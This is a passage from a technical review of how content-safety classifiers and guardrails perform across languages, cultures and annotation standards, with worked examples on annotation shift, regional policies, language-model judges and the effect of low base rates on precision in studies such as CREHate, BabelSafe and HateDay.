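The two studies, which appear to disagree, changed different things. The localised prompts in LoDNA are requests for the same harmful information as the literal ones, and nobody relabelled them, so comparing the two sets can detect a manifestation shift but not the effect of a new taboo or a different judgment of harm. The content-generation prompts in SEA-SafeguardBench differ from the general ones in topic, labelling rules and base rate, and all three differences contribute to what Tasawong and colleagues call a cultural disparity.

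The results also depend on the languages tested. The models in LoDNA had lost nearly all of the English signal on the literal prompts, so rewording could hardly reduce it further. Most classifiers in the Southeast Asian study kept most of their English performance on translated prompts, so local wording could still lower it substantially. A larger model that handles Hausa as well as it handles Thai might show an effect of local wording that the small models in LoDNA could not.

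LoDNA is evidence that operators should not assume a small model's good results on English harms carry over to Twi or Hausa, even when the wording is literal. It doesn't show that a classifier with good Hausa would also understand local idioms. Operators can use the general and in-the-wild subsets of SEA-SafeguardBench to estimate the language gap separately for familiar and local topics, as long as the harm is clear. The content-generation subset shows that classifiers do not reproduce local judgments of contested requests, but it doesn't show how much of the failure comes from ignorance of the culture and how much from a difference in policy. Many of its prompts may have no single local judgment to reproduce, since four annotators from the same country could not always reach a majority.

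## Studies of who labels what as harmful

Annotation shift is a systematic difference between communities in what counts as harmful, as distinct from the disagreement that can occur among annotators from the same country. It is the hardest shift to detect because it can occur while the prompts and the classifier stay the same.

### How a new standard changes an old score

Suppose a source community considers 100 of 1,000 prompts harmful. A classifier catches 90 of them and flags 5% of the other 900, which makes 45 false alarms. People in the target community send the same 1,000 prompts and agree about the 100, but they also consider 50 of the others harmful. The classifier flags 5% of the 50, or 2.5 on average, so its TPR there is

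(90 + 2.5) / (100 + 50) = 0.617.

The target community could also have a narrower standard and consider 50 of the original 100 harmless. If the classifier had flagged 45 of those 50, they become false alarms:

| Measure | Source labels | Target adds 50 harmful prompts | Target removes 50 harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 100 | 150 | 50 |
| Flagged prompts | 135 | 135 | 135 |
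| TPR | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| FPR | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.095 |
| Precision | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.33 |

Unlabelled prompts from the target can't reveal any of this, because they have the same wording, scores and 135 flags as the source prompts. Under covariate shift, unlabelled prompts would at least show that the mix of prompts had changed.

To calculate the TPR, the operator also needs to know which labels changed, not just how many. If the target labels 50 more prompts as harmful, the TPR could be anywhere from 0.60, if the classifier flagged none of them, to 0.90, if they include all 45 of its former false alarms.

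Lowering the threshold is unlikely to help. To return to a TPR of 0.90, the classifier would have to catch 135 of the 150 harmful prompts, including at least 35 of the 50 new ones. If it can't tell the new ones from harmless prompts, it would also flag about 70% of all harmless prompts.

Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *From Languages to Geographies* that "Paki" is a neutral abbreviation for "Pakistani" in Pakistan but a racial slur in the United Kingdom. They surveyed 75 hate speech datasets in eight languages and found that most of the English tweets whose authors they could locate came from the United States and the United Kingdom. The English datasets systematically lacked information on where the annotators came from, so an operator often cannot tell whose standard a benchmark represents.

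### The same posts judged in five countries

To measure annotation shift, researchers need crossed annotation, in which annotators from both communities label the same items. If each community labels only its own posts, a difference in the share of harmful labels may come from the posts or from the annotators.

In *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023) had annotators from Australia, the United Kingdom, Singapore, South Africa and the United States label the same 1,580 English posts, a set called CREHate. They took 980 posts from an existing dataset that mostly reflects North America. The other 600 came from Reddit and YouTube, where the researchers searched for keywords suggested by people in the four countries outside North America. All 1,061 annotators read the same definition of hate speech. Five people per country labelled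 each post, and their majority vote became the country's label.

All five countries agreed on only 56.2% of the posts. Agreement between two countries averaged 78.8%, ranging from 74.0% for Singapore and South Africa to 83.7% for Australia and the United Kingdom.

Annotator groups from Singapore and South Africa disagreed on 26% of posts, but much of this disagreement would occur without any difference between countries. When the researchers ignored nationality and drew two random groups of five labels for each post, the groups disagreed on 19% of posts. The seven-point difference is more than eight standard deviations, so chance can't explain it. Recruitment may explain part of it, because Singapore's annotators came from a different crowdsourcing platform than everyone else's.

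The researchers also had five language models classify the posts. The models' answers stay the same whichever country's labels serve as the standard, so any change in accuracy comes from the labels alone (accuracy in percent):

| Model | US labels | Singapore labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 80.6 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 70.6 | 71.9 |
| OPT | 69.3 | 64.1 |
| Orca 2 | 69.1 | 68.6 |
| Flan-T5 | 67.5 | 68.2 |

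GPT-4 is the most accurate by either standard, but its lead over GPT-3.5 shrinks from ten points to three, and OPT drops from third place to last. Changing the labels can therefore change how models rank as well as their measured accuracy. Singapore's annotators agreed with one another less than the American ones did, and noisier labels lower measured accuracy. But this doesn't fully explain the gap, because GPT-4 was also less accurate for Singapore on posts where all five of a country's annotators agreed, at 87.1% compared with 95.3% for the United States. Asking GPT-4 whether a post was hateful "in Singapore" slightly lowered its accuracy on Singapore's labels, to 73.3%. These models date from 2023 or earlier, so newer ones may follow such an instruction better.

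### What culture adds to age, gender and ethnicity

Annotators from two countries may also differ in age or education, which could explain part of their disagreement. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, tried to separate these influences. Among 1,062 candidate records they found only eight datasets that reported both the demographics and the geographic background of raters. The eight include CREHate and three others that illustrate how much the designs vary:

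- DIVE has 636 raters, who live in the United Kingdom or the United States but were born in more than ten countries. They rated 1,000 AI-generated images, with about 32 ratings per image.
- PRISM has about 1,300 raters from many countries, who rated their own conversations with chatbots.
- *D3CODE* (2024) has 4,309 raters in 21 countries, who judged how offensive texts were, with about 30 ratings per text.

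The researchers assigned raters to cultural zones, groups of countries with similar values and history, using an established map based on the World Values Survey. They then modelled the ratings, in simplified form, as

H_ij = β_0 + β_D·D_i + β_C·C_i + u_i + v_j + ε_ij.

H_ij is rater i's rating of item j. D_i is the rater's age, gender and, where known, ethnicity, and C_i is their cultural zone. u_i is the rater's remaining tendency to give high or low ratings, v_j is the severity of the item, and ε_ij is the leftover error. If culture matters beyond demographics, adding C_i should improve the fit and shrink the variance of u_i.

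Adding culture to the model improved the fit in six of the eight datasets. The variance between raters fell by 4.8% in D3CODE, 1.1% in both CREHate and PRISM, and an average of 4.6% across the eight datasets. In DIVE, cultural zone predicted ratings on its own but added nothing once the model included demographics, perhaps because the raters lived in only two countries and ethnicity already captured much of the same information. The PRISM result is weak evidence because no two people rated the same conversation, so the effect of a stricter rater can't be separated from that of a worse conversation.

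The model captures only whether a cultural zone gives higher or lower ratings overall, so a reduction of about 5% does not show that culture is unimportant. Suppose two communities each consider 100 of 1,000 prompts harmful, but only 50 of these are the same. Their average ratings could be identical, in which case C_i would explain nothing. Yet a classifier that perfectly matched one community's judgments would flag only half of the prompts the other considers harmful.

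Saakyan and colleagues therefore also looked for individual items that only one culture would consider unsafe. They divided countries into four quadrants according to whether their values are traditional or secular, and whether people emphasize survival or self-expression. If k of n raters in a quadrant call an item unsafe, the estimated share θ of that quadrant who would do so follows a Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k) distribution. From this they calculated the probability that a majority would call the item unsafe, H = P(θ > 0.5). An item counts as culturally sensitive if

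H for one quadrant × (1 − H) for each of the other quadrants > 0.5.

One D3CODE comment attacks the Roman Catholic Church. None of the eight raters from the secular, self-expression quadrant found it offensive, while all five from the traditional, self-expression quadrant did. H is 0.002 for the first group and 0.984 for the second, so the product for these two quadrants alone is 0.98.

By this rule, 10.9% of D3CODE's items, 11.1% of CREHate's and 13.9% of DIVE's were culturally sensitive. With a cut-off of 0.7 instead of 0.5, the overall share fell to about 3%. Some of these items probably qualify by chance, because the rule accepts quadrants with as few as three raters. If two quadrants have three raters each, and every rater has the same one-in-three probability of calling an item unsafe, the item qualifies 19% of the time. This is less of a problem for D3CODE because it has more raters,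 but a comparison with randomly mixed groups, like the one in CREHate, would show how much of the 10% is due to chance.

Even if the 10% is real, the resulting loss of TPR depends on the share of items already labelled harmful. On the balanced benchmark in the earlier example, relabelling a tenth of all items as harmful lowered TPR from 0.90 to 0.76. If that share were only a tenth, as among the 1,000 prompts here, the same change would lower TPR from 0.90 to 0.48.

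### Members of a targeted group and everyone else

Annotation shift can also occur within one country and language. In *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025), 828 people in the United States labelled 6,822 English items about eight groups, including Muslims, women and Black people. The items are machine-generated statements from ToxiGen, many of them set in an invented conversation. Three members of the targeted group and three outsiders rated how toxic each item would be to that group.

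The two panels disagreed on 27.5% of items. Outsiders more often saw toxicity where members did not, especially in statements about women, Jewish people and LGBTQ+ people. For statements about Asian people, members more often saw toxicity where outsiders did not. Some of this disagreement is ordinary inconsistency among raters, which is considerable with three raters per panel (Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.30 to 0.47 across the targeted groups).

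The direction of disagreement determines which error rate rises. A classifier that follows outsiders' labels would mainly raise false alarms on statements about women, as in the last column of the worked example, but would mainly miss harm in statements about Asian people. These effects partly cancel out when averaged over all eight groups. Suvarna and colleagues found that existing toxicity detectors were 63.6% accurate on average when measured against the group members' labels.

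### Random error, interpretation and policy

Two communities with the same standard can still produce different labels, because annotators make mistakes. In the worked example, suppose the communities share a standard, but a careless annotator marks a random 50 of the 900 harmless prompts as harmful. The classifier flags 5% of those too, so its measured TPR again falls to 0.62. Using more annotators can help separate mistakes from a difference in standards. If five people label each prompt and each makes such mistakes independently at the same rate, a majority vote would mislabel only one or two of the 900, whereas a difference in standards would remain however many people voted.

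Annotators can also read the same policy in different ways. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) looked for such differences in 350 chatbot conversations from DICES, each rated by the same 123 people. They listed the concepts present in each conversation, such as "model: changing the subject", and fitted simple rules that use these concepts to predict each person's labels. They then compared these rules with ones fitted to experts' labels.

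Some annotators misunderstood the task and marked a conversation as unsafe because the user was abusive, although the instructions were to judge only the chatbot's reply. Others considered it unsafe for a chatbot to change the subject instead of rejecting a harmful claim, or to ask a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The policy didn't settle whether these replies were unsafe. Clearer instructions would correct the misunderstanding, but someone has to decide whether changing the subject is good enough, and people with different values may decide differently. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between an ambiguous policy and a conflict of values is often unclear for this reason.

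The design of a study determines how much annotators can apply their own values. In prescriptive annotation, they apply a written policy, and a label that departs from it is a mistake. In descriptive annotation, they give their own view, and disagreement is part of the result. A prescriptive study shows whether people in a new community can apply the source's policy, but not whether they would have chosen it. Many studies fall in between. CREHate's annotators, for example, received a shared definition of hate speech but decided for themselves what met it.

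The wording of the question matters too. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Just a strange pic*, had 637 people rate AI-generated images and analysed their 5,372 written comments. Raters described harms outside the given categories, such as fear at a distorted face or at red paint that looked like blood. They also consistently judged images more harmful to others than to themselves. Two benchmarks could therefore have different labels from the same community if raters were asked "Does this harm you?" for one and "Would this harm others?" for the other.

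### Policies derived from regional law

Communities can also differ in their written policies. In *BabelSafe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, formerly called ML-Bench, from 17 laws, bills and guidelines on AI. It covers 13 language settings, counting Canadian French separately from French. A language model extracted rules from each document in its original language, and other models wrote prompts and replies that break or follow each rule. Five models then judged whether each item violated its rule, and the researchers kept only items on which at least four agreed.

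The pipeline produced 157 rules for Chinese, 90 for French, 20 for Korean and 10 for Turkish. These counts are a poor measure of how much the policies differ. The Dutch, Spanish and Italian rules all come from the same text, the EU AI Act, but number 41, 40 and 45, in 10, 9 and 13 categories respectively. The Chinese total is higher than the Turkish one partly because the researchers used five Chinese documents and only one Turkish bill.

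Many of the rules are also duties for AI developers, such as human oversight, risk management and conformity assessment. A prompt can violate one, for example if the user asks how to skip required monitoring. This policy differs from Llama Guard's list of harms, but the difference reveals little about what people in Turkey or the Netherlands would find harmful in a chat.

Classifiers with general harm categories missed most of the violations. The table gives TPR and FPR for simple prompts and for versions disguised as professional requests:

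| Classifier | Simple prompts, TPR / FPR | Disguised prompts, TPR / FPR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B | 0.94 / 0.27 | 0.72 / 0.00 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 0.67 / 0.22 | 0.21 / 0.02 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.44 / 0.06 | 0.04 / 0.00 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.30 / 0.04 | 0.16 / 0.01 |

GPT-OSS-Safeguard received the relevant rule with every item, and the other three classifiers did not. Qwen3Guard's F1 on PolyGuard's multilingual prompts was 0.85, so its low TPR here is unlikely to be mainly a language problem, and it was applying a different policy. However, the disguised prompts are harder for every classifier, so missing rules are not the only cause. An operator enforcing a rule also usually won't know in advance which one a prompt might break, so GPT-OSS-Safeguard's task here is easier than it would be in practice.

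To check the labels, the researchers used prescriptive annotation, showing native speakers an item with its rule and asking whether the item broke it. The written rules didn't eliminate disagreement. Individual answers matched the benchmark's label 81.6% of the time overall, but only 72.6% for replies, which the researchers had designed to be borderline.

### Language models as annotators

Researchers increasingly use language models to label test items because crossed annotation by people is expensive. Switching models can then change the labels, just as switching communities can. Oesterling and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4o and Qwen3-8B, label the replies about drugs and weapons in BeaverTails, one of the datasets in Hu's benchmark. Any two models disagreed on 10 to 20% of the items, even though all five judged the same English text. BeaverTails has no detailed annotation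 guidelines, so the models had to fill in parts of the policy themselves.

The risk is greater when the judge grades replies in several languages. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, Gaikwad (2026) sent 75 harmful prompts to Llama-3.1-8B in English and in machine translations into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. Llama-Guard-3-1B, a small classifier, judged the replies. It marked none of the 75 replies to the English prompts as unsafe, but 35 of the 375 replies to the translated prompts (9.3%), a statistically significant difference.

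The significance test treats the grades as correct. If the classifier wrongly flagged about one in eleven harmless replies outside English and none in English, the test would give the same result even if no reply were unsafe. Gaikwad acknowledges that the study lacks a check on the classifier and that no Yoruba speaker verified the six Yoruba replies behind the highest rate. On BabelSafe, Zhao, Chen and colleagues found that Llama-Guard-3-1B, the classifier Gaikwad used, flagged about 45% of harmful items and about 45% of harmless ones, no better than guessing. Those items test a different policy, so the figures don't carry over to Gaikwad's replies, but they show that the classifier needs its own validation.

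Some researchers have checked their judges against native speakers. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.84 for Hindi and Bengali and 0.81 for Marathi, using only the labels safe and unsafe. In *IndicSafe* (2026), 18 bilingual annotators checked 3,000 replies, and GPT-4o's agreement with them averaged 0.64. *IndicSafe* used four labels, including "refusal" and "ambiguous", which leaves more room for disagreement, so the figures do not show that its judge was worse.

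In both studies the people followed essentially the same guidelines as the model. High agreement therefore means that the model applies those guidelines as a native speaker would, but not that it can predict what the speaker's community considers harmful. Saakyan and colleagues tested this by having models predict the majority judgment of each cultural quadrant. On D3CODE, neither fine-tuned models nor prompted ones (Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano) consistently did better than always answering "unsafe". Fine-tuned models were somewhat better at finding items on which cultures disagree, with an F1 of about 0.72, which could help researchers decide which items to send to human annotators.

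*AILuminate*, a chatbot benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, has an automatic evaluator that combines the verdicts of several models. According to *AILuminate* (2025), MLCommons chose the combination to minimize the number of violations that pass as safe and to give repeatable results. MLCommons keeps the exact method secret so that developers can't exploit it. Neither aim guarantees equal accuracy across languages, since an evaluator that flagged nearly every Hindi reply would meet both. Comparing AILuminate scores between languages would require the evaluator's true and false positive rates in each language, measured against native speakers' judgments.

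### Local judgment or a common standard

Whether the classifier in the worked example failed depends on whose standard it should follow. One argument for local judgment is that local people know of dangers that a global standard would miss. *Pluralis v0.1* (Parrish, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone asking whether to pack an e-cigarette for a trip. The question is unremarkable in most countries, but bringing an e-cigarette into Singapore, Taiwan or India can be illegal. Another argument is that the people who bear the harm are better placed to judge it. Suvarna and colleagues treat the targeted group's labels as correct because outsiders lack its experience, and they warn that averaging everyone's labels can erase a minority's view.

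That second argument can also count against local judgment, because a community's majority may be the source of the harm. One CREHate post wishes Uganda well in fighting "violent homosexuality". Eleven of 15 raters from the secular, self-expression quadrant considered it hateful, but only one of five from the secular, survival quadrant did. A classifier that followed the second group's labels would protect gay people there less. Local labels can also restrict legitimate speech, as when annotators for Myanmar labeled as harmful a request for a blog post defending criticism of Buddhism. A common standard gives everyone the same protection and makes scores comparable, but the culture of the people who write it will influence it.

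An operator who flags whatever any group considers harmful is still choosing between the groups' views, because this policy adopts the strictest view on every topic. The number of flags also grows with each group the operator adds.

Under a common standard, the 50 extra prompts in the worked example remain harmless by definition. The TPR is still 0.90, and transfer means that the classifier applies the same policy equally well to the new community's language and topics. Local annotators are still necessary, because someone who doesn't know the local ethnic slurs can't apply a policy against them, but the annotators interpret the policy rather than replace it. Under local judgment, the TPR is 0.62 and the English labels are no longer valid for those 50 prompts, so the operator has to collect new labels even for texts that already have them. For a classifier that takes a written policy as input,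 transfer could also mean that it follows each community's policy as accurately as the original one, which has to be tested with several policies.

Parrish and colleagues had raters in six Asia-Pacific countries judge safety and cultural appropriateness separately, so an operator can apply a common standard to some harms and local judgment to others. For example, giving someone a clock is safe, but it is inappropriate in Chinese-speaking cultures because the phrase for it sounds like the phrase for attending a funeral. An annotator with only one label who objects to the clock has to call it harmful or ignore the taboo. Separate labels let the operator measure how well safety judgments transfer without counting every difference in manners as a classifier error.

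## Representative samples from platforms: how base rates change the result

In nearly all the datasets discussed so far, researchers chose the share of harmful items, often around half. Harm is usually much rarer on a platform, so most of a classifier's flags can be wrong there even if its TPR and FPR stay the same.

### Why most flags are wrong when harm is rare

Suppose the example classifier, with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05, screens 100,000 posts, of which 1% are harmful. It flags 900 of the 1,000 harmful posts and 4,950 of the 99,000 harmless ones, so its precision is 900/5,850, or 15%. If only 0.3% of the posts are harmful, it correctly flags 270 posts and wrongly flags 4,985, so its precision is 5%. With the same TPR and FPR, its precision on the balanced benchmark was 95%.

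The calculation is shorter with odds:

odds that a flagged post is harmful = π / (1 − π) × TPR / FPR.

Here the true positive rate is 18 times the false positive rate, so a flag multiplies the odds that an item is harmful by 18. On a balanced test, those odds rise from 1:1 to 18:1. At a base rate of 1%, they rise from 1:99 to 18:99, which means more than five false alarms for every correct flag.

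| Base rate | Precision | F1 | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 1.0% | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.65 |
| 0.3% | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.49 |

F1 falls along with precision, and average precision falls because the classifier now flags more harmless posts for every harmful one at each threshold. The size of the drop in average precision depends on the full distribution of scores, so the last column assumes that the scores of harmful and harmless posts follow bell curves of equal width, placed so that one threshold gives a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05.

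In medicine, precision is called positive predictive value. It falls in the same way when a test moves from a clinic where half of the patients have the disease to a screening programme where one person in 100 has it. This is why a positive screening result usually leads to a second test rather than directly to treatment. But a negative result is more likely to be correct in screening than in the clinic. Likewise, at a base rate of 1%, only about one in 940 of the posts that the classifier does not flag is harmful.

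### One day of tweets

*HATEDAY* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) measures performance at real base rates, using 240,000 tweets drawn at random from everything posted on Twitter on September 21, 2022. The sample has 20,000 tweets for each of eight languages and each of four countries where English is the main language on Twitter. Three annotators per language or country followed written guidelines to label every tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral.

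Hateful tweets made up less than 2% of every sample and 0.7% on average. The share was 1.0% in German and 0.3% in Indonesian. Among the four countries, it ranged from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India, so a single base rate for English would be wrong for both. At those rates, the example classifier would have a precision of 3% in Kenya and 24% in India.

The researchers then ran public hate speech classifiers on these tweets and on two conventional kinds of test: a pool of existing academic datasets, and HateCheck, a set of functional tests in which each short example probes a known difficulty. Average precision across classifiers, languages and countries was 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on the academic datasets and 9.4% on the HateDay tweets.

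### How much of the drop the base rate explains

Tonneau and colleagues conclude that conventional tests greatly overestimate real-world performance. This is true of the precision a moderator would experience, but part of the drop in average precision is due to the lower base rate, as with the Southeast Asian benchmark.

As a rough estimate under the bell-curve assumption, a classifier with an average precision of 87% on a test where half of the items are hateful would score about 11% where 0.7% are hateful, if its TPR and FPR stayed the same at every threshold. The measured score of 9.4% is close to that. If more than half of the functional tests are hateful, the same 87% reflects a weaker classifier, and the expected score is below 11%.

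For the academic datasets, the calculation gives the opposite result. If a fifth of their posts are hateful, a score of 40% there would correspond to only about 2% on HateDay. The classifiers would then have separated hate from other posts better on ordinary tweets than on the academic data. That is plausible, because researchers often collect such data by searching for keywords, which picks up many harmless posts that resemble hate. These calculations are only illustrations, since the averages combine many classifiers and real scores do not follow bell curves exactly.

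Comparisons between communities have the same problem. Perspective, a widely used commercial service that scores comments for toxicity, had an average precision of 42.9% on Indian tweets and 9.1% on Kenyan ones. Under the same assumption, a classifier with the Indian score would drop to about 15% at Kenya's base rate. The Kenyan figure rests on 31 hateful tweets and has a margin of error of six points, so the rarity of hate in Kenya could account for nearly all of the gap between the two scores. Treating that gap as a measure of unequal protection could be badly misleading.

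The Spanish results need a further explanation. On the academic data, an open-source classifier called RoBERTuito scored 72.6% and Perspective scored 50.9%. On tweets from HateDay, RoBERTuito scored 8.2% and Perspective scored 34.1%, a difference well outside the margins of error. A lower base rate alone could reverse their order only if their precision-recall curves crossed. It is more likely that the academic data includes some of RoBERTuito's training data, or very similar data.

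### Offensive posts and unfamiliar targets

One difficulty is offensive language that doesn't attack a group. On average, such posts made up about a third of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample. They share swear words and insults with hate speech and are much more common. HateDay contains 2.5 offensive tweets for every hateful one in French and 19 in Portuguese.

The ratio of offensive to hateful posts can change precision even when the base rate of hate stays the same. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of hateful posts, 30% of offensive ones and 0.5% of neutral ones, and 1% of posts are hateful in each of two communities. With the French ratio, the classifier's FPR is 1.2% and its precision is 42%. With the Portuguese ratio, its FPR is 6.2% and its precision is 13%. This difference comes from covariate shift among the non-hateful posts, so correcting the score for the base rate of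 hate would not remove it.

Some of the highest-scoring neutral tweets quoted hate speech in order to criticize it. Others were replies that might have been hateful, but nobody could tell without the rest of the conversation.

The targets of hate also differ. Up to 66% of hateful tweets in German targeted political groups, while none in Arabic did, and 41% of hate in India concerned religion, mostly Islam. Academic datasets contain relatively little political hate, and in ten of the twelve samples it was overrepresented among the hateful tweets that classifiers missed.

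Across the twelve samples, classifiers scored higher where the targets in academic datasets resembled those on Twitter (a correlation of 0.76). The amount of labelled data had no significant correlation with performance. This suggests that a developer should look for data whose targets match those on the platform before collecting more of the usual data. But twelve samples are few, and the base rate may explain part of the correlation. Average precision partly reflects the base rate, which was highest in India, where the targets matched well, and low in the United States, where they matched poorly.

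### The same day under a narrower policy

For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) sampled 540,000 tweets from the same day as HateDay. For each of the same eight languages and four countries, they drew 30,000 tweets at random and another 15,000 with probability proportional to engagement (likes, replies, retweets and quotes). Averaged over the eight languages, 0.29% of the random tweets were hateful, less than half the 0.7% in HateDay.

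A narrower definition probably explains much of the difference. HateDay counted attacks on political groups, such as "Greens are vermin". The newer study followed Twitter's policy at the time, which protected groups defined by race, ethnicity, nationality, religion, gender or sexual orientation. In German, where political hate was most common, the rate fell from 1.0% in HateDay to 0.25% in the newer study. Two-thirds of HateDay's German hate was political, and excluding it would lower the rate to 0.34%, which is most of the drop.

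But the definition of protected groups can't explain the whole drop in India, from 1.7% to 0.56%. HateDay's religious hate alone came to about 0.7% of Indian tweets, and the newer policy covers religion too. Stricter checking may have contributed, since the first author reviewed every tweet that any annotator had marked as hateful.

A base rate therefore depends on both the community and the policy. If the example classifier's TPR and FPR stayed the same, its precision on the same day of Twitter would be 11% at HateDay's average base rate and 5% at the newer one. An operator who takes a base rate from one study and error rates from another has to check that both studies define harm the same way.

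The newer study gives both the base rate and the best classifier's average precision for each language. The last column shows what the example classifier's precision would be if its TPR and FPR were identical everywhere:

| Language | Hateful tweets | Best classifier's average precision | Example classifier's precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.60% | 31% | 10% |
| Turkish | 0.50% | 2% | 8% |
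| Spanish | 0.32% | 28% | 5% |
| Arabic | 0.25% | 8% | 4% |
| German | 0.25% | 12% | 4% |
| English | 0.19% | 11% | 3% |
| Indonesian | 0.12% | 8% | 2% |
| Portuguese | 0.11% | 21% | 2% |

The base rate doesn't explain the poor result in Turkish. Hate was more than twice as common there as in English, which should have made a high average precision easier to reach, yet the score was only 2%. The best classifier was Perspective, which does not officially support Turkish. Hate was rarest in Portuguese, but the classifier scored higher there than in English. However, the Portuguese sample contains only 32 hateful tweets, so that score is uncertain.

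### A useful ranking without a usable yes/no decision

Tonneau and colleagues found no threshold, in any of the languages, at which a classifier had both high precision and high recall. They also tested GPT-5.1, a general-purpose model that OpenAI has since replaced with stronger ones. Its recall was high but its precision was very low, and because it answered only yes or no, there was no threshold to adjust. A platform that deleted every flagged tweet would either delete many tweets wrongly or leave a lot of hate up.

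The same classifiers still ranked tweets well. About half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores. At the average base rate, roughly 45 of every 1,000 tweets in that top group are hateful, compared with three of every 1,000 tweets drawn at random. Automatically deleting the group would remove about 21 harmless tweets for each hateful one. A human reviewer would find about 15 times as many hateful tweets in the group as in a random sample of the same size.

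The amount of review that a given level of recall requires follows from the same quantities:

share of posts to review = TPR × base rate / precision.

HateDay used this formula to estimate moderators' workload. If moderators reviewed the top-scoring 1% of tweets, they would find 20 to 40% of the hateful tweets in most languages and countries. Reviewing 10% would find 70 to 90%, though only 40% in Turkish. For English, reviewing 10% would mean reading 5.1 million tweets a day.

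Platforms can reduce moderators' workload by reviewing popular posts first, since two-thirds of the hateful tweets in the newer study had received no engagement ten minutes after posting. Tonneau and colleagues simulated such a system, with three people reviewing each tweet. With Twitter's reported number of moderators, it would have prevented an average of 24.5% of engagement with hateful tweets across six languages. English, French and German users would have benefited, but Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese tweets would have remained almost unmoderated. Preventing 80% of engagement with hateful tweets would have cost about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue in English alone and 7.9% in all eight languages.

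These estimates are somewhat optimistic because the simulation ranks tweets by their engagement in the first ten minutes and then counts that same engagement as prevented. In practice, a moderator can prevent only later engagement, which early popularity predicts imperfectly. The more general result, that a ranking can direct human attention well even when no cut-off makes automatic action safe, doesn't depend on this timing assumption.

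### Operating at a low false-positive rate

A system without human reviewers needs a much lower FPR. For half of the flags to be correct, true and false flags must be equally common, so

FPR = TPR × π / (1 − π).

With bell-shaped scores, the example classifier reaches 50% precision at a TPR of 0.68 and an FPR of 0.7% when 1% of posts are harmful. When only 0.3% are harmful, it reaches the same precision at a TPR of 0.48 and an FPR of 0.14%. At that base rate, even a classifier that catches every harmful post needs an FPR of about 0.3% or lower to reach 50% precision.

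Few benchmarks contain enough harmless items to measure very low false positive rates. A classifier with a false positive rate of 0.14% would raise one or two false alarms on 1,000 harmless items. Zero false alarms on those items would still be compatible with a true rate of up to 0.3% at the 95% confidence level.

Two classifiers that look similar at the default threshold can differ greatly at low false positive rates (FPRs). *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) compares a classifier before and after further training on harmful requests that a chatbot fails to refuse. The original needed an FPR of 5 to 10% to catch as many harmful requests as the retrained versions caught at 1%. On a platform with a million harmless prompts a day, the original would raise 50,000 to 100,000 false alarms a day, compared with 10,000 for the retrained versions.

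Classifiers that write out their reasoning can lose most of their recall when few false positives are allowed. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) examined GuardReasoner-VL-3B, a model that reasons about text and images. For 99.8% of items, the model assigned its verdict a probability of practically 0 or 1. When Na limited the false positive rate to 1%, it kept about a tenth of its recall.

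Such scores fail because they contain ties. Suppose that 3% of harmless items get the top score, along with most of the harmful ones. A threshold below that score flags all of these items, giving a false positive rate of at least 3%, and a threshold above it flags nothing. The model may make good yes/no decisions on a balanced benchmark, but the operator cannot trade some recall for fewer false alarms.

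Na tested one reasoning guard on one family of benchmarks to support a competing design, ResponseGuard, which gives a score without reasoning. The result is a reason to check a reasoning guard's scores before deployment, but it isn't evidence that all such guards behave this way. When ResponseGuard checked chatbot answers sentence by sentence at a permissive threshold of 0.5, it stopped 95% of harmful answers early but also interrupted 28.5% of harmless ones. If 1% of answers were harmful, only about 3% of the answers it interrupted would be harmful.

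### From social media posts to chatbot prompts

The same arithmetic applies to chatbots, but Twitter's base rates are a poor guide to how often chatbot prompts are harmful. In *TRACE* (2026), a test of 18 guardrails, PolyGuard-8B missed 9.58% of harmful prompts and flagged 9.11% of harmless ones, both low rates for that test. If one prompt in ten were harmful, 52% of its flags would be correct, compared with 9% if one in 100 were harmful.

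Public chat logs give some idea of which of these cases is more realistic. *WildChat* (2024) collected conversations from users who received free access to ChatGPT in return for sharing them. Two automatic detectors, Detoxify and OpenAI's moderation service, together flagged 10.46% of user messages as toxic. *ShareChat* (2025) collected conversations that users of five chatbots had made public. Between 6.8% and 9.7% of these conversations included a toxic user message, depending on the detector. The rate was about 3 to 4% for Perplexity and 11 to 13% for Grok, so the base rate may depend on the product even within one language.

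These are flag rates, which false alarms can inflate considerably. If the detectors performed like the example classifier, a flag rate of 10.46% would correspond to a base rate of about 6%, but with an FPR of 10% the base rate would be below 1%. Detoxify detects rudeness, obscenity, threats and insults, so it may miss a polite request for help making a weapon and flag a user who swears at the chatbot over a coding error. People who agree to share their conversations may also ask for different things than people who don't.

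None of these overall figures gives the base rate of harmful requests in a particular language. A chatbot equivalent of HateDay would require a random sample of prompts from each language, labelled by people according to the guardrail's policy. Chatbot companies have the necessary logs but rarely share them, as Li and colleagues observed about usage data in general. Without such a sample, nobody outside the companies can say whether a guardrail's precision in Hausa is closer to 50% or 5%.

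False alarms do more harm in chatbots than on social media, partly because a person can review a post after publication but can hardly review a prompt while its author waits for an answer. Ranking prompts is still useful for choosing which ones to send to a slower, more accurate classifier, or which accounts to examine afterwards.

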